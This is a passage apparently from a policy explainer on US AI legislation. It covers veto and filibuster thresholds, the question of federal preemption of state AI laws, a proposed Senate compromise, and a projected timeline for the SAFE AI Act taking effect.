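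The election doesn't change who runs the NSA or the Commerce Department. Executive Order 14409 remains in force until a president withdraws it, and Commerce keeps its power to send export-control letters. The state laws continue on their own timetable. Trump can veto any bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. This is one reason Maloy's support for SAFE matters more than a single House vote usually would.

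The hardest disagreement will probably be over state law. In March, the White House asked for a statute that would override much of it, but the three leading bills would leave stronger state laws in place. The Senate draft that Stan described in September offers one possible compromise, in which companies would get a single national rule in exchange for accepting a duty of care and a government power to block models. Bullock's objection to the Great American AI Act would also apply to this compromise if it overrode state laws on subjects well beyond those the federal law covered.

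Even a quick agreement would take a long time to have much effect. If the SAFE AI Act passed unchanged and Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, most of it would take effect on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before his term ends. His Commerce Secretary would have the emergency power in the meantime, but the next administration would do nearly all the testing.
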